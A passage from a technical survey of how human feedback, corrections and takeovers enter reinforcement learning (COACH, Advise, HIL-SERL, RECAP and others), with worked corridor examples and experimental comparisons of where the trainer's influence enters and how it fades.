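If the trainer reports only the immediate reward, this sum also serves as policy evaluation. Suppose the agent walks straight from A to the goal and gets feedback of 0, 0 and 10. The 10 arrives at t = 2, so it is discounted to 8.1 and updates all three steps at once. On average, these updates equal REINFORCE's, and E-COACH converges to a local optimum under the usual conditions for policy gradient methods (or gets stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is also zero). Advantage feedback also works, because later actions have an average advantage of 0 under the agent's own policy, so crediting their advantages to earlier steps adds noise but no bias.

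The paper also claims convergence for trainers who give 1 when an action matches the policy they have in mind and 0 otherwise, on the grounds that following this policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + … and any mismatch removes a term. This argument holds only if the task never ends. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the correct policy earns only 2.71 from A before the episode stops, while stepping to B and then alternating between B and C forever earns 5.74. E-COACH treats the labels as rewards, so it has the same problem with positive circuits that Knox and Stone found. Their remedy of sending the agent back to A after each success would fix this, because the correct policy would then earn 10. Using −1 for wrong actions would also work here, since it lowers the value of the loop to 1.47.

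In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards, as expected, and had difficulty with advantages. Advantages change whenever the policy does, so TAMER has to keep updating its predictions. In principle it could still handle them, because the best action always has the highest advantage, and MacGlashan and colleagues reported elsewhere that it did.

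### Keeping a critic for the unobserved steps

COACH doesn't use R, which is wasteful if the task provides it. PACMAN combines R with human feedback (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming*). At every step, the critic computes a TD error and updates its values from the environmental reward. If the trainer gives feedback, it replaces the TD error in the actor's update; otherwise, the actor uses the TD error as usual.

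Because the feedback replaces the TD error, a persistent trainer can override the reward completely. If she always presses −1 for Right in C and +1 for Left, the actor never uses a TD error there, so it learns to turn back even though the critic has received the 10 points.

If she misses half the steps in C at random, the TD errors outweigh her presses at first, because Right is worth 5.28 more than Left to an agent that picks either with equal probability. But this gap shrinks as the agent improves, while her presses stay just as strong. If the agent always goes Right in A and B and the critic is accurate, the two influences balance when the gap is 2. The agent then goes Right in C about 94% of the time, and this rate holds for as long as she keeps pressing.

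We can learn little about this conflict from the experiments because PACMAN also has a planner that contains the rules of the task. In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger, for example, the rules require the taxi to be at the passenger's location first. Lyu and colleagues tested the system on this game and on a grid of four rooms, with simulated feedback that was helpful or misleading. In some tests half the feedback was missing, in others 30% of it had the wrong sign, and in the hardest both occurred.

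PACMAN learned quickly in all conditions. Without the planner, the same combination of actor, critic and feedback learned more slowly, and misleading feedback in the taxi game delayed learning for a long time. Most of PACMAN's robustness therefore seems to come from the planner.

### Multiplying two policies

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues present Advise, which handles conflicting sources by weighing how much evidence each one has. It estimates the probability that an action is right from its labels (approvals and disapprovals), each correct with probability p. If p = 0.8 and an action has two more approvals than disapprovals, that probability is 0.94, or odds of about 16 to 1. If only one action in each state can be right, labels on the other actions also count, so two approvals of Right and two disapprovals of Left give Right odds of 256 to 1 instead of 16 to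 1.

The agent also forms a policy from its own experience of R, and Advise multiplies the two:

π(a|s) ∝ π_reward(a|s) × π_human(a|s)

Bayes' rule combines the reward-based policy and the trainer's labels, as two independent sources of evidence, by multiplying their probabilities for each action and rescaling. Suppose the policy gives Right a probability of 0.3 and the labels give it 0.94. The products are 0.28 for Right and 0.04 for Left, so after rescaling the agent goes Right with probability 0.87.

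For this to work, evaluation must provide the probability that each action is best, as well as an estimate of each Q-value. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a distribution for every action value. To estimate these probabilities, the agent draws a value for each action many times and counts how often each action has the highest value.

The trainer's influence then fades without a schedule. Once the agent's own experience gives Right a probability of 0.999, mistaken labels with odds of 16 to 1 against Right lower that probability only to 0.984. But too many early mistakes by the trainer can prevent the agent from getting that experience. If a trainer wrongly approves Left ten times, the odds against Right exceed a million to 1, and an agent without strong estimates of its own will almost never try Right.

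The experiments used a simulated teacher and small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. The table compares Advise with a version of reward shaping that adds the labels to the reward. A score of 0 means the method did no better than Bayesian Q-learning alone, and 1 is the maximum.

| Feedback | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, shaping |
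|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, always correct | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10% of steps, always correct | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Half of steps, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Every step, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |

In most of these cases, Advise also beat action biasing and control sharing, which steer only the choice of action. With labels barely better than chance, Advise gave the teacher's feedback little weight, while shaping made the Pac-Man agent much worse. Shaping also produced the familiar loops. In Frogger, where crossing the road earned 500 points, the agent got stuck if a label was worth more than 1 point. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

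The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it was given the true value of p while the other methods kept settings that Griffith and colleagues had tuned for perfect feedback. So they also tested Advise with wrong values of p when the true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating p can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states, Advise still helped with its setting unchanged, while the other methods had almost no effect without new tuning.

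### People outperform the perfect teacher

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who labelled moves in recorded games. The algorithm assumed p = 0.7. A simulated teacher labelled the same moves by checking whether they matched one policy that always won.

| Teacher | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
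|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The simulated teacher did worse than the researchers had expected. It marked good moves as wrong when its own policy would have chosen differently, while people could approve of several ways to win. The scores are averages over 1,000 games of learning. Q-learning always found an optimal policy eventually, so the labels affected only how fast it learned.

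People gave no label 30% of the time. Agents did best when they treated this silence as approval, even when the teachers had been told it would count as disapproval, so the interpretation did not need to match the instructions. However, the moves in the videos were better than random, so assuming that every move was good would have helped in this test. That assumption may not help an agent that makes many mistakes.

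### Comparing runs

A trainer may find it easier to say which of two runs she prefers than to judge a single step. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses such comparisons in policy iteration. From a given state, the agent does one run for each action, taking that action first and then following its current policy. Comparing these runs shows which actions are better. A learning method called label ranking then uses the comparisons to rank actions in other states, and the new policy selects the highest-ranked action in each state.

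Policy improvement requires only this ranking. Suppose the coin-flipping agent is in B, and the trainer prefers whichever run reaches the goal sooner. Runs that start with Right take 7 steps on average, and runs that start with Left take 13. When the trainer compares one run of each kind, she prefers Right 76% of the time and Left 21%, and the rest are ties. Over nine comparisons that don't end in a tie, the majority favours Right 97% of the time.

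Evaluation is still necessary, but it now consists of running the policy and comparing the outcomes. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) notes that many such algorithms keep the cycle of evaluation and improvement but can't pass numerical values from state to state. The agent therefore needs separate rollouts for each state where it makes a direct comparison, and long tasks can require a large number of them.

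Comparisons also help when the right numbers are hard to choose. Wirth and colleagues give the example of cancer treatment, where a patient's death should count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. With comparisons, it is enough to rank any run in which the patient survives above any in which the patient dies.

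The action that wins most comparisons doesn't always have the highest expected return. Suppose one action always earns 5, and another earns 6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The risky action wins 60% of comparisons, but its expected return is only 3.6. The policy improvement theorem applies to expected returns, so it doesn't guarantee that switching to the risky action is an improvement.

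Wirth and colleagues distinguish comparison-based methods from advice because the comparisons replace the numerical reward instead of supplementing it. Some methods first fit a reward model to the comparisons, while others use the comparisons to change the policy directly. In their experiments, Fürnkranz and colleagues computed preferences from the scores of whole runs, so they tested the improvement step, not how well people compare runs.

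### Learning from rejection alone

Comparing runs requires at least two of them, but often the agent has only one action and a verdict on it. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, put such verdicts directly into the improvement step. Their method, PMPO, chooses the new policy to maximise

c · E_good[log π(a|s)] − (1 − c) · E_bad[log π(a|s)] − κ · KL(π_old, π)

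E_good and E_bad are averages over approved and rejected actions, and c sets their relative weight. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the old one.

When the trainer only approves actions, the method imitates them and the last term is unnecessary, but the term is essential when the trainer only rejects actions. Suppose the agent in B can also wait, and its old policy goes Left with probability 0.4, goes Right with probability 0.4 and waits with probability 0.2. The trainer rejects Left. Without the last term, the objective can grow without limit as the probability of Left approaches 0, regardless of whether the agent goes Right or waits. With the term and κ = 2.5, the best new policy never goes Left and keeps the other two actions in their old proportions, so it goes Right two thirds of the time.

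On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure run, PMPO learned from rejected actions alone if κ was high enough, but its performance could collapse otherwise. In another experiment, a robot arm had to learn to stack objects from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. Imitating all the recordings earned an average reward of 24. Adding approvals for steps in the first 40,000 attempts raised this to 26, adding rejections instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose the data to make the effect strong, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

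These verdicts came from value functions, not directly from people. On the control tasks, the agent proposed four actions in each state, and a Q-function learned from R approved the best two and rejected the others. In the stacking experiment, a value function labelled each step by the sign of its advantage. Both methods still estimated values as usual, but converted them into binary labels. A trainer could supply the same labels by pressing one of two keys, but she would then have to judge the long-run consequences of each action herself.

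## How can a person steer actions while the agent learns from its own reward?

A trainer can also influence only the agent's choice of actions, while the agent learns from its own reward. PIES already did this, using advice converted into potentials. Knox and Stone tested two simpler methods that use the human model Ĥ directly.

Action biasing adds the weighted model to the action values, but only to choose an action:

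a = argmaxₐ [ Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) ]

In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability min(β, 1) and otherwise chooses by its own rule, such as ε-greedy.

Action biasing weighs the advice against the agent's own estimates. Suppose Ĥ is mistakenly +1 for Left in C and 0 everywhere else. Once the agent knows that Right is worth 10 there and Left 8.1, the mistake changes its choice only if β is above 1.9. Under control sharing with β = 0.3, the same mistake sends the agent Left on 30% of its visits to C, however large the difference in value. Control sharing works even if Ĥ and Q are on different scales, but it switches abruptly between two policies, which can make the agent behave erratically. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer who is still teaching then finds it harder to give clear feedback.

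### How many steps good advice saves

An agent that flips a coin needs 2 steps on average to get from A to B, because every step Left is wasted. In each later cell, it goes back half the time and has to return before it can try again. If tₖ is the average number of steps between first reaching cell k and first reaching the next one, then

tₖ = 1 + ½(tₖ₋₁ + tₖ)

so tₖ = tₖ₋₁ + 2. The averages are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and for n cells they add up to n(n + 1). An agent with good advice needs n steps. This gives the 12 and 3 steps already seen for three cells, and 420 and 20 for twenty.

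The advice keeps helping after the first success because one-step Q-learning passes the value back only one cell per episode. With twenty cells and α = 1, the guided agent finishes this in 400 steps, compared with an average of 3,270 without advice.

### What the agent learns from steered steps

After the agent acts, it computes its TD error from R and Q alone, whereas Q augmentation also includes βĤ. But the trainer still affects which steps the agent learns from, and how this affects learning depends on the algorithm.

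Suppose a model is right about A and B but mistakenly favours Left in C, and the agent shares control with it at β = 0.9. The agent then turns back in C nine times out of ten. Q-learning is off-policy, so the agent still learns that Right in B is worth 9. SARSA evaluates the combined policy of agent and model, under which Right in B is worth only 3.32.

This can also change the ranking of actions. If B also has the longer detour to the goal, worth 8.1, SARSA estimates the value of Right in B at about 4.3 and ranks the detour higher. That ranking is correct for an agent that keeps turning back in C. As β fades, SARSA's estimates approach the values of the agent's own policy, and the route through C ranks higher again.

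When the agent stores a separate value for each state-action pair in a table, the usual convergence results cover both cases. The agent must still keep trying every pair, and each pair's learning rates must have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. Under these conditions, Q-learning learns the right values no matter who chooses the actions, even if the trainer is always wrong and β never fades, although the agent will keep behaving badly until someone reduces β. SARSA also requires β and the random exploration to fade to 0 together, slowly enough that the agent never stops trying every action.

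Strong advice can violate the exploration condition. Under action biasing with β = 5, a greedy agent that starts from zero never goes Right in C because of the mistaken +1 for Left, so it never finds the 10 points. Applying ε-greedy to the biased values fixes this, because each of the two actions then has a probability of at least ε/2 at any β. In control sharing, the agent uses its own rule, including its random moves, only with probability 1 − β, so at β = 1 it always follows the model and stops exploring.

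Knox and Stone didn't prove convergence for their own agents, which used function approximation. They doubted that anyone could establish, "without brittle assumptions about the human", the correctness of a system that lets a trainer step in at any time. The tabular argument avoids such assumptions because it concerns only what the agent finally learns, and it gives no bound on how much time bad advice can waste.

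### Two networks side by side

*DQN-TAMER* applies action biasing to neural networks. One network learns Q from the environmental reward with deep Q-learning (DQN), and a second learns Ĥ from the trainer's responses with Deep TAMER. The agent adds their outputs only when it chooses an action. The weight on Ĥ starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

Most of the tests used a simulated observer in two small games, a maze on an 8 × 8 grid and a taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. In the maze, the observer gave +1 when a step brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. Its feedback arrived up to two steps late, and the delays followed a different pattern from the one the agent assumed. The results are averages over 30 runs.

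Adding the feedback to DQN's reward improved on plain DQN only when the feedback arrived without delay. Rarer feedback slowed every method that used it, and it slowed Deep TAMER most because Deep TAMER learns only from feedback. When the observer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the environmental reward and did best overall.

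The evidence on wrong feedback is more limited. It comes from a demonstration in which a small robot car learned to get through a real maze using a person's facial expressions as feedback. A classifier scored a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1. The car learned its way even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the demonstration did not compare this method with others.

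### When the person takes the controls

A takeover is control sharing in which the person sets β to 1 whenever she likes and supplies the action herself. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built HIL-SERL around this idea in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator watches a robot arm learn and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

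The task reward is sparse. A classifier uses camera images to give a positive reward only when the task is complete. Collecting the examples to train it usually takes about five minutes. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. These go into one data store, and the robot's own steps go into another. Corrected steps go into both. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so a correction usually counts for much more than one of the robot's own steps.

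Neither the Q-update nor the policy update contains a term for human feedback. The correction affects which steps policy evaluation learns from and how often, but the environmental reward still determines their value. Late takeovers are therefore less dangerous than in proxy value propagation. If the agent turns back in C and the operator doesn't correct it until B, exact evaluation still gives Left in C a value of at most 8.1 and Right a value of 10.

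Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections. Both methods had the same number of episodes and a similar amount of intervention. The table shows success in 100 trials on five of the tasks.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
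| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL was also faster, at 5.4 seconds per attempt on average instead of 9.6. Imitation copies the operator's pace, whereas discounting favours speed.

Luo and colleagues tested how much the corrections contributed by replacing them with 200 demonstrations on three tasks. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard to correct halfway through. The robot also learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower without live corrections. Corrections seem to matter most when the robot can go wrong gradually enough for someone to step in.

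They also warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot with long takeovers, especially early in training, because this makes the value estimates too high. The data near the goal then probably consists mostly of the operator's successful actions, so the network has little basis for estimating what the robot's own actions there would lead to. Short, specific corrections worked better, and by the end of training the robot needed none.

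### Learning from the decision to intervene

*RLIF* (2023) uses no task reward and instead derives a reward from the expert's decisions about when to intervene. If each takeover counted as −1 and everything else as 0, an agent in the corridor would learn to avoid whatever makes the trainer step in. It could learn this even if she steered rather badly, because the reward depends on when she takes over, not on how well she steers afterwards. *RLIF* therefore doesn't rely strongly on an optimal expert.

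Here the trainer's takeovers determine the reward. Evaluation and improvement proceed as usual, with the same underlying algorithm as HIL-SERL, but the agent learns to avoid takeovers instead of maximising R. In the corridor, this works only if the trainer takes over whenever the agent does something it should stop doing. If she lets it pace between A and B, pacing earns 0, and reaching the goal earns no more.

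### Corrections that count as good by definition

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trains much larger models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called RECAP, which combines the robot's own attempts with expert takeovers.

People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A value function learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, and its predictions are used to estimate the advantage of every recorded action. The model then learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, each paired with the text label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot later performs the task, its input includes the positive label, so it tends to produce better actions.

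Amin and colleagues always give corrected actions the positive label, so a correction overrides the advantage estimated from the value function during policy improvement. It also affects evaluation, because the value function can learn from the same attempts.

They write that this rule is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Suppose the trainer wrongly moves the agent Left in C. With exact values, HIL-SERL would score that step at 8.1 and keep preferring Right. RECAP would train the policy to imitate her, although the step has an advantage of −1.9 for an agent that otherwise always goes Right.

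The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, learning from attempts on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The comparison was with a model that, after its general training, had learned the task only from demonstrations. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the harder laundry task.

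It isn't clear how much of this came from the takeovers, because the main experiments don't compare the same task with and without them. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots improved over two rounds without any takeovers, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In another test without takeovers, they learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts. Box assembly, where successes per hour doubled, used 360 attempts with takeovers and 600 without in each round. Amin and colleagues see takeovers mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help exploration, and leave speed and fine detail to the robot's own practice.

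*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops and keeps the rule that corrections always count as positive. This rule may be risky for humanoids. *ROVE* points out that people struggle to control a whole body and dexterous hands at once, so their interventions are often hesitant or wrong, and a robot that treats them as expert examples can learn these faults.

*BEE* (2026) keeps the robot close to a predicted human correction in directions of movement where people's corrections tend to agree, and lets it follow its own reward more freely in the others. A correction model predicts how a person would change the VLA's proposed action and how much such changes vary in each direction. *BEE* weights each direction by the inverse of that variance. If people correct a gripper's sideways position to within 1 mm but its height only to within 5 mm, the sideways correction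 counts 25 times as much.

The correction thus constrains policy improvement without fully determining the resulting policy. *BEE* reached 91.2% on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods that use reinforcement learning to improve a VLA. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real-world tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) instead uses the corrections in policy evaluation, by shaping the critic's values around the actions that people took.

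### Asking less of the person

All these systems need someone to watch closely, and people can do only a limited number of things at once. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, asked thirteen people to control a simulated robot arm with their muscles while using a keyboard to reward or punish it. The participants gave less feedback than when giving feedback was their only task, though their control was not significantly worse.

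One way to save effort is to get more out of each response. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, let the trainer give relative feedback, such as "more to the left". She doesn't have to know the right action, only which way to change the current one. A network φ learns to predict these changes, and the agent applies it repeatedly to its own proposed action:

a ← a + φ(s,a)

The refinement stops when the changes become small or it reaches a limit. During training, the agent refines its actions this way in every second episode, and the guidance ends after a set number of episodes. The learner is off-policy and its reward stays the same, so the advice affects only the choice of action.

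Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a simplified billiards game and on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without collisions. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 labels cut training time by about a third. Matching that speed-up took five times as many labels when they only marked an action as good or bad. On the walking task, reinforcement learning alone made no progress, while 350 to 500 relative labels were enough. It took almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. With demonstrations, only 50 to 100 labels were needed, but simply heading for the goal worked about as well, so this task may not need much human knowledge.

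Programs provided the labels in these comparisons. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes by choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". A policy trained in simulation with these labels then guided a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions.

The same network can also correct a finished policy without changing its values. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate dropped from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. Labels could also make the robot pass obstacles on a preferred side in 96% of cases, without lowering its success rate. But in a very different environment, large corrections made the policy worse.

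The agent can also ask for help less often. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes SPARQ, which asks for an action only when progress has reversed or stalled. It must then wait before asking again, and there is a fixed limit on the total number of queries. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up a cube, with a program in place of the person, the success rate was 61% without help.

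| When the robot asks | Success | Queries per successful pick |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 100% | 1.33 |
| When progress stalls or reverses (SPARQ) | 100% | 0.66 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |

SPARQ halved the number of queries, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H say this is because the task is simple, so help is about equally useful at any time. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks, but haven't tested it on any. SPARQ also changes the reward by adding the feedback and subtracting a penalty for each query. They argue from the theorem on potential-based shaping that the best policy stays the same, but they give no potentials for these two terms, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

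*UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned model to supervise the robot. The model estimates the value of continuing with the current action, decides whether to intervene, and proposes a short sequence of recovery movements. When it takes over, those movements go into the robot's training data, as an operator's would. The model then acts as the trainer in control sharing, and it too must leave the robot room to explore, because if it steps in too readily, the robot can't learn where its own actions would have led.

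## Which entry point works best, and when should the person's influence fade?

Most of the experiments so far used different tasks, trainers and values of β, so their results are hard to compare. Ranking the entry points requires keeping the trainer's model, the task and the learning algorithm the same and changing only where the model enters. Knox and Stone (2010) did this for eight methods in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*.

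### Eight ways to use the same model

The task was Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point for every step until the car reaches the top. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER agents on it. Knox and Stone took two of the resulting human models (Ĥ), one from a trainer whose agent performed near the middle of the group and one from the trainer with the best agent. They kept each Ĥ fixed while SARSA(λ) learned from the environmental reward for 500 episodes, and repeated every condition at least 30 times.

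| Method | How Ĥ enters | Does its weight fade? | Result compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Added to the reward | Yes | Better |
| Extra feature | An additional input to the Q-function | No | Worse |
| Starting values | Q learns to match βĤ before training | No | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Added to Q in choices and updates | No | Better |
| Extra action | A new action, "do what Ĥ prefers" | No | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
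| Action biasing | Added to Q in choices only | Yes | Best total reward with both models |
| Control sharing | Sometimes chooses the action | Yes | Second-best total reward |
| Potential-based shaping | Its maximum in each state serves as a potential | No | Little effect |

A method succeeded if it beat both SARSA(λ) and an agent that only followed Ĥ, either in total reward or in reward over the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than the agent that followed Ĥ. The gains went beyond faster learning. When Knox and Stone gave plain SARSA(λ) 1,000 episodes, it still finished behind almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500.

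The extra feature probably failed because a linear Q-function has a single weight for it, so every update to that weight changes the estimates for all states and actions. This helped in the corridor example but is a problem when the right weight differs from place to place.

Potential-based shaping did little for a different reason. Its potential was

φ(s) = maxₐ Ĥ(s,a)

and the agent received a bonus proportional to the change in φ from one state to the next. In the earlier TAMER example, the trainer's model was −0.5 for Left and 0 for Right in every cell of the corridor. The maximum is then 0 in every cell, so the bonus is always 0 too. All of her advice was about which way to go, and taking the maximum discards it. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback mostly compares the actions within a state, and has little to do with how good the state is. They add that the trainers may have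 adapted to TAMER, which has no use for information about states.

The starting values of Q also mattered. On its own, SARSA(λ) did best when all estimates started at 0, which is higher than any true value in Mountain Car and so encourages exploration. But these high estimates make advice counterproductive. When the agent follows the trainer, the advised action's estimate falls, and the other actions look better until the agent tries them and learns that they are worse. With estimates starting at 0, reward shaping was the only method that consistently finished ahead of SARSA(λ). Nearly every method did better when the estimates started at about −120, roughly a good policy's return from the worst starting point.

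### What happens when β is wrong

Knox and Stone tried four to six values of β for each method that needed one and reported the results for the best value. A designer doesn't know that value in advance, so in 2012 they tested the four most successful methods over a range of β. They used two tasks, Mountain Car and cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. They looked at how badly each method did at its worst β, how wide its range of useful β values was, and whether the same values worked on both tasks.

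Action biasing and control sharing worked best, with no clear winner between them. At their best settings, both beat SARSA(λ) and the TAMER agent on both tasks, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. Q augmentation did so only on cart pole, and by a smaller margin. Reward shaping improved on SARSA(λ) in Mountain Car, but on cart pole even its best β made no significant difference. Methods did better the more directly they acted on the choice of action, and worse the more they changed the update to Q. Q augmentation, which does both, finished in between.

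The corridor suggests why action biasing tolerates a bad β. Suppose the trainer praises every step Right and nothing else. Action biasing can only push the agent towards the goal, however large β is, and at a very high β the agent follows her. With reward shaping, once the same praise is worth more than 2.68 points per step, the best policy is to go back and forth between B and C instead of heading for the goal.

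However, this ranking rests on limited evidence. Both tasks are small, and every result comes from SARSA(λ) with a linear Q-function. One of the researchers trained the cart-pole model, and nobody tested a bad trainer. β faded in every method except Q augmentation, so the entry point may not explain all of the gap between Q augmentation and action biasing. The comparison between reward shaping and action biasing is cleaner because β faded in both. Advise, which combines whole policies, later beat both action biasing and control sharing in most of the tests by Griffith and colleagues.

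### Does the ranking hold for deep networks?

*DQN-TAMER*'s results in two small games fit the ranking, because action biasing coped with delayed feedback and adding the feedback to the reward did not. But *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* warns that the simulated observer in those games, which measured distance to the goal, may not represent real trainers well, who are biased towards praise and change their standards over time. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) still described effective ways of combining the two rewards as "yet to be explored".

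Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025) made a more recent comparison in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. Their agent learned to defend a simulated computer network using PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The teacher was another agent that had trained for 100 episodes. The results for each condition are averages over 10 runs of 500 episodes.

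Adding a reward bonus for following the teacher made no noticeable difference, and neither did giving the network the teacher's recommendation as an extra input. In one version, the network weighted that input heavily by the end of training, but the recommended action still wasn't among the agent's top four choices.

Using the feedback to influence the agent's choice of action worked better. Tholl and colleagues multiplied the probability of every action the teacher did not recommend by a factor that rose from 0 to 1. The agent's score started at about 50, dipped to about 40 as the teacher's influence faded, and then recovered. The dip was larger when they removed the teacher abruptly. All methods eventually reached about 60.

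They ranked a fourth method first. It added a term to the actor's loss,

−log π(a_teacher|s)

which gets smaller as the recommended action becomes more likely. This puts the advice into policy improvement, an entry point that the experiments with SARSA(λ) couldn't include because SARSA(λ) has no separate actor. The agent matched its teacher after about 20 episodes, compared with 110 for plain PPO, which caught up with the guided agents after about 180.

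These results support the old ranking within its limits, with the reward and the extra feature again near the bottom. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the teacher's influence faded at a separate rate for each method, and the winner also had a changing exploration bonus. The teacher was a program that could recommend an action at every step, which few people could do for long.

Recent work on robots gives more support to changing the value update. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from HIL-SERL, in which a person's takeovers influence learning only through the recorded steps. When the person rescues a failing attempt, the final success also raises the estimated values of the earlier mistakes. The new method looks for the stretch where progress went backwards. If the critic gives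 the action the robot would have taken a higher value than the person's correction, the method subtracts the difference from the learning targets in that stretch, mostly towards its end. A further term pulls the policy towards the person's action.

Liu and colleagues' method raised average success over five real tasks to 82.5%, from 58% with HIL-SERL, and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47% to 32%. They removed its changes to the critic and the actor separately on only one task. Success on that task fell from 90% to 60% without the change to the critic, and to 80% without the change to the actor.

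*ReF-HIL* found a similar pattern. It learns a separate value estimate from successful human experience, and penalises the main critic for valuing human-like actions below that estimate. Without this, the success rate fell on all five tasks, including from 95% to 46.7% on cable routing. Keeping the robot's actions close to human ones was less reliable, helping on some tasks but hurting on gear assembly.

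These robot studies don't overturn the 2012 results, because they measure what a better critic adds when the person already controls some of the robot's actions in every condition. The purpose of changing the update also differs, since reward shaping and Q augmentation add the trainer's opinion to the values, whereas Liu and colleagues correct errors that the trainer's takeovers helped to cause.

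Adding an opinion to the values can still go badly wrong. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent had to climb a ladder, so the researchers raised the value of going up. The agent then climbed down so it could climb up again. However, *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a reward bonus for demonstrated actions led to better long-term performance, especially when the demonstrations were imperfect.

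### How long does a mistake last?

The simplest fading rule for action choice, from 2010, multiplies β by 0.98 after every episode, so β halves every 34 episodes and falls to 13% of its initial value after 100.

Suppose the agent in the corridor already has the optimal values, and that they stay fixed. Right in C is worth 1.9 more than Left, but the trainer's model mistakenly prefers Left by 2. Under action biasing, the agent goes Left as long as 2β is greater than 1.9, which means β above 0.95. If β starts at 2, then after n episodes it is

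2 × 0.98ⁿ

This stays above 0.95 up to n = 36, so the agent follows the trainer's mistake for 37 episodes. From the 38th on, it goes Right, even though the trainer hasn't changed her mind.

The mistake's duration grows less than proportionally with the starting β. If β starts at 20, the mistake lasts 151 episodes, only about four times as long. If the true gap were 0.1 instead of 1.9, the mistake would last 183 episodes, but each wrong step would lose much less reward. The calculation assumes that episodes end, which may require a limit on their length, as with PIES.

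Control sharing recovers more gradually. If the trainer's model starts by choosing every action, it still sends the agent Left on 47% of its visits to C in the 38th episode. That share takes 149 episodes to fall below 5%, regardless of the size of the true gap.

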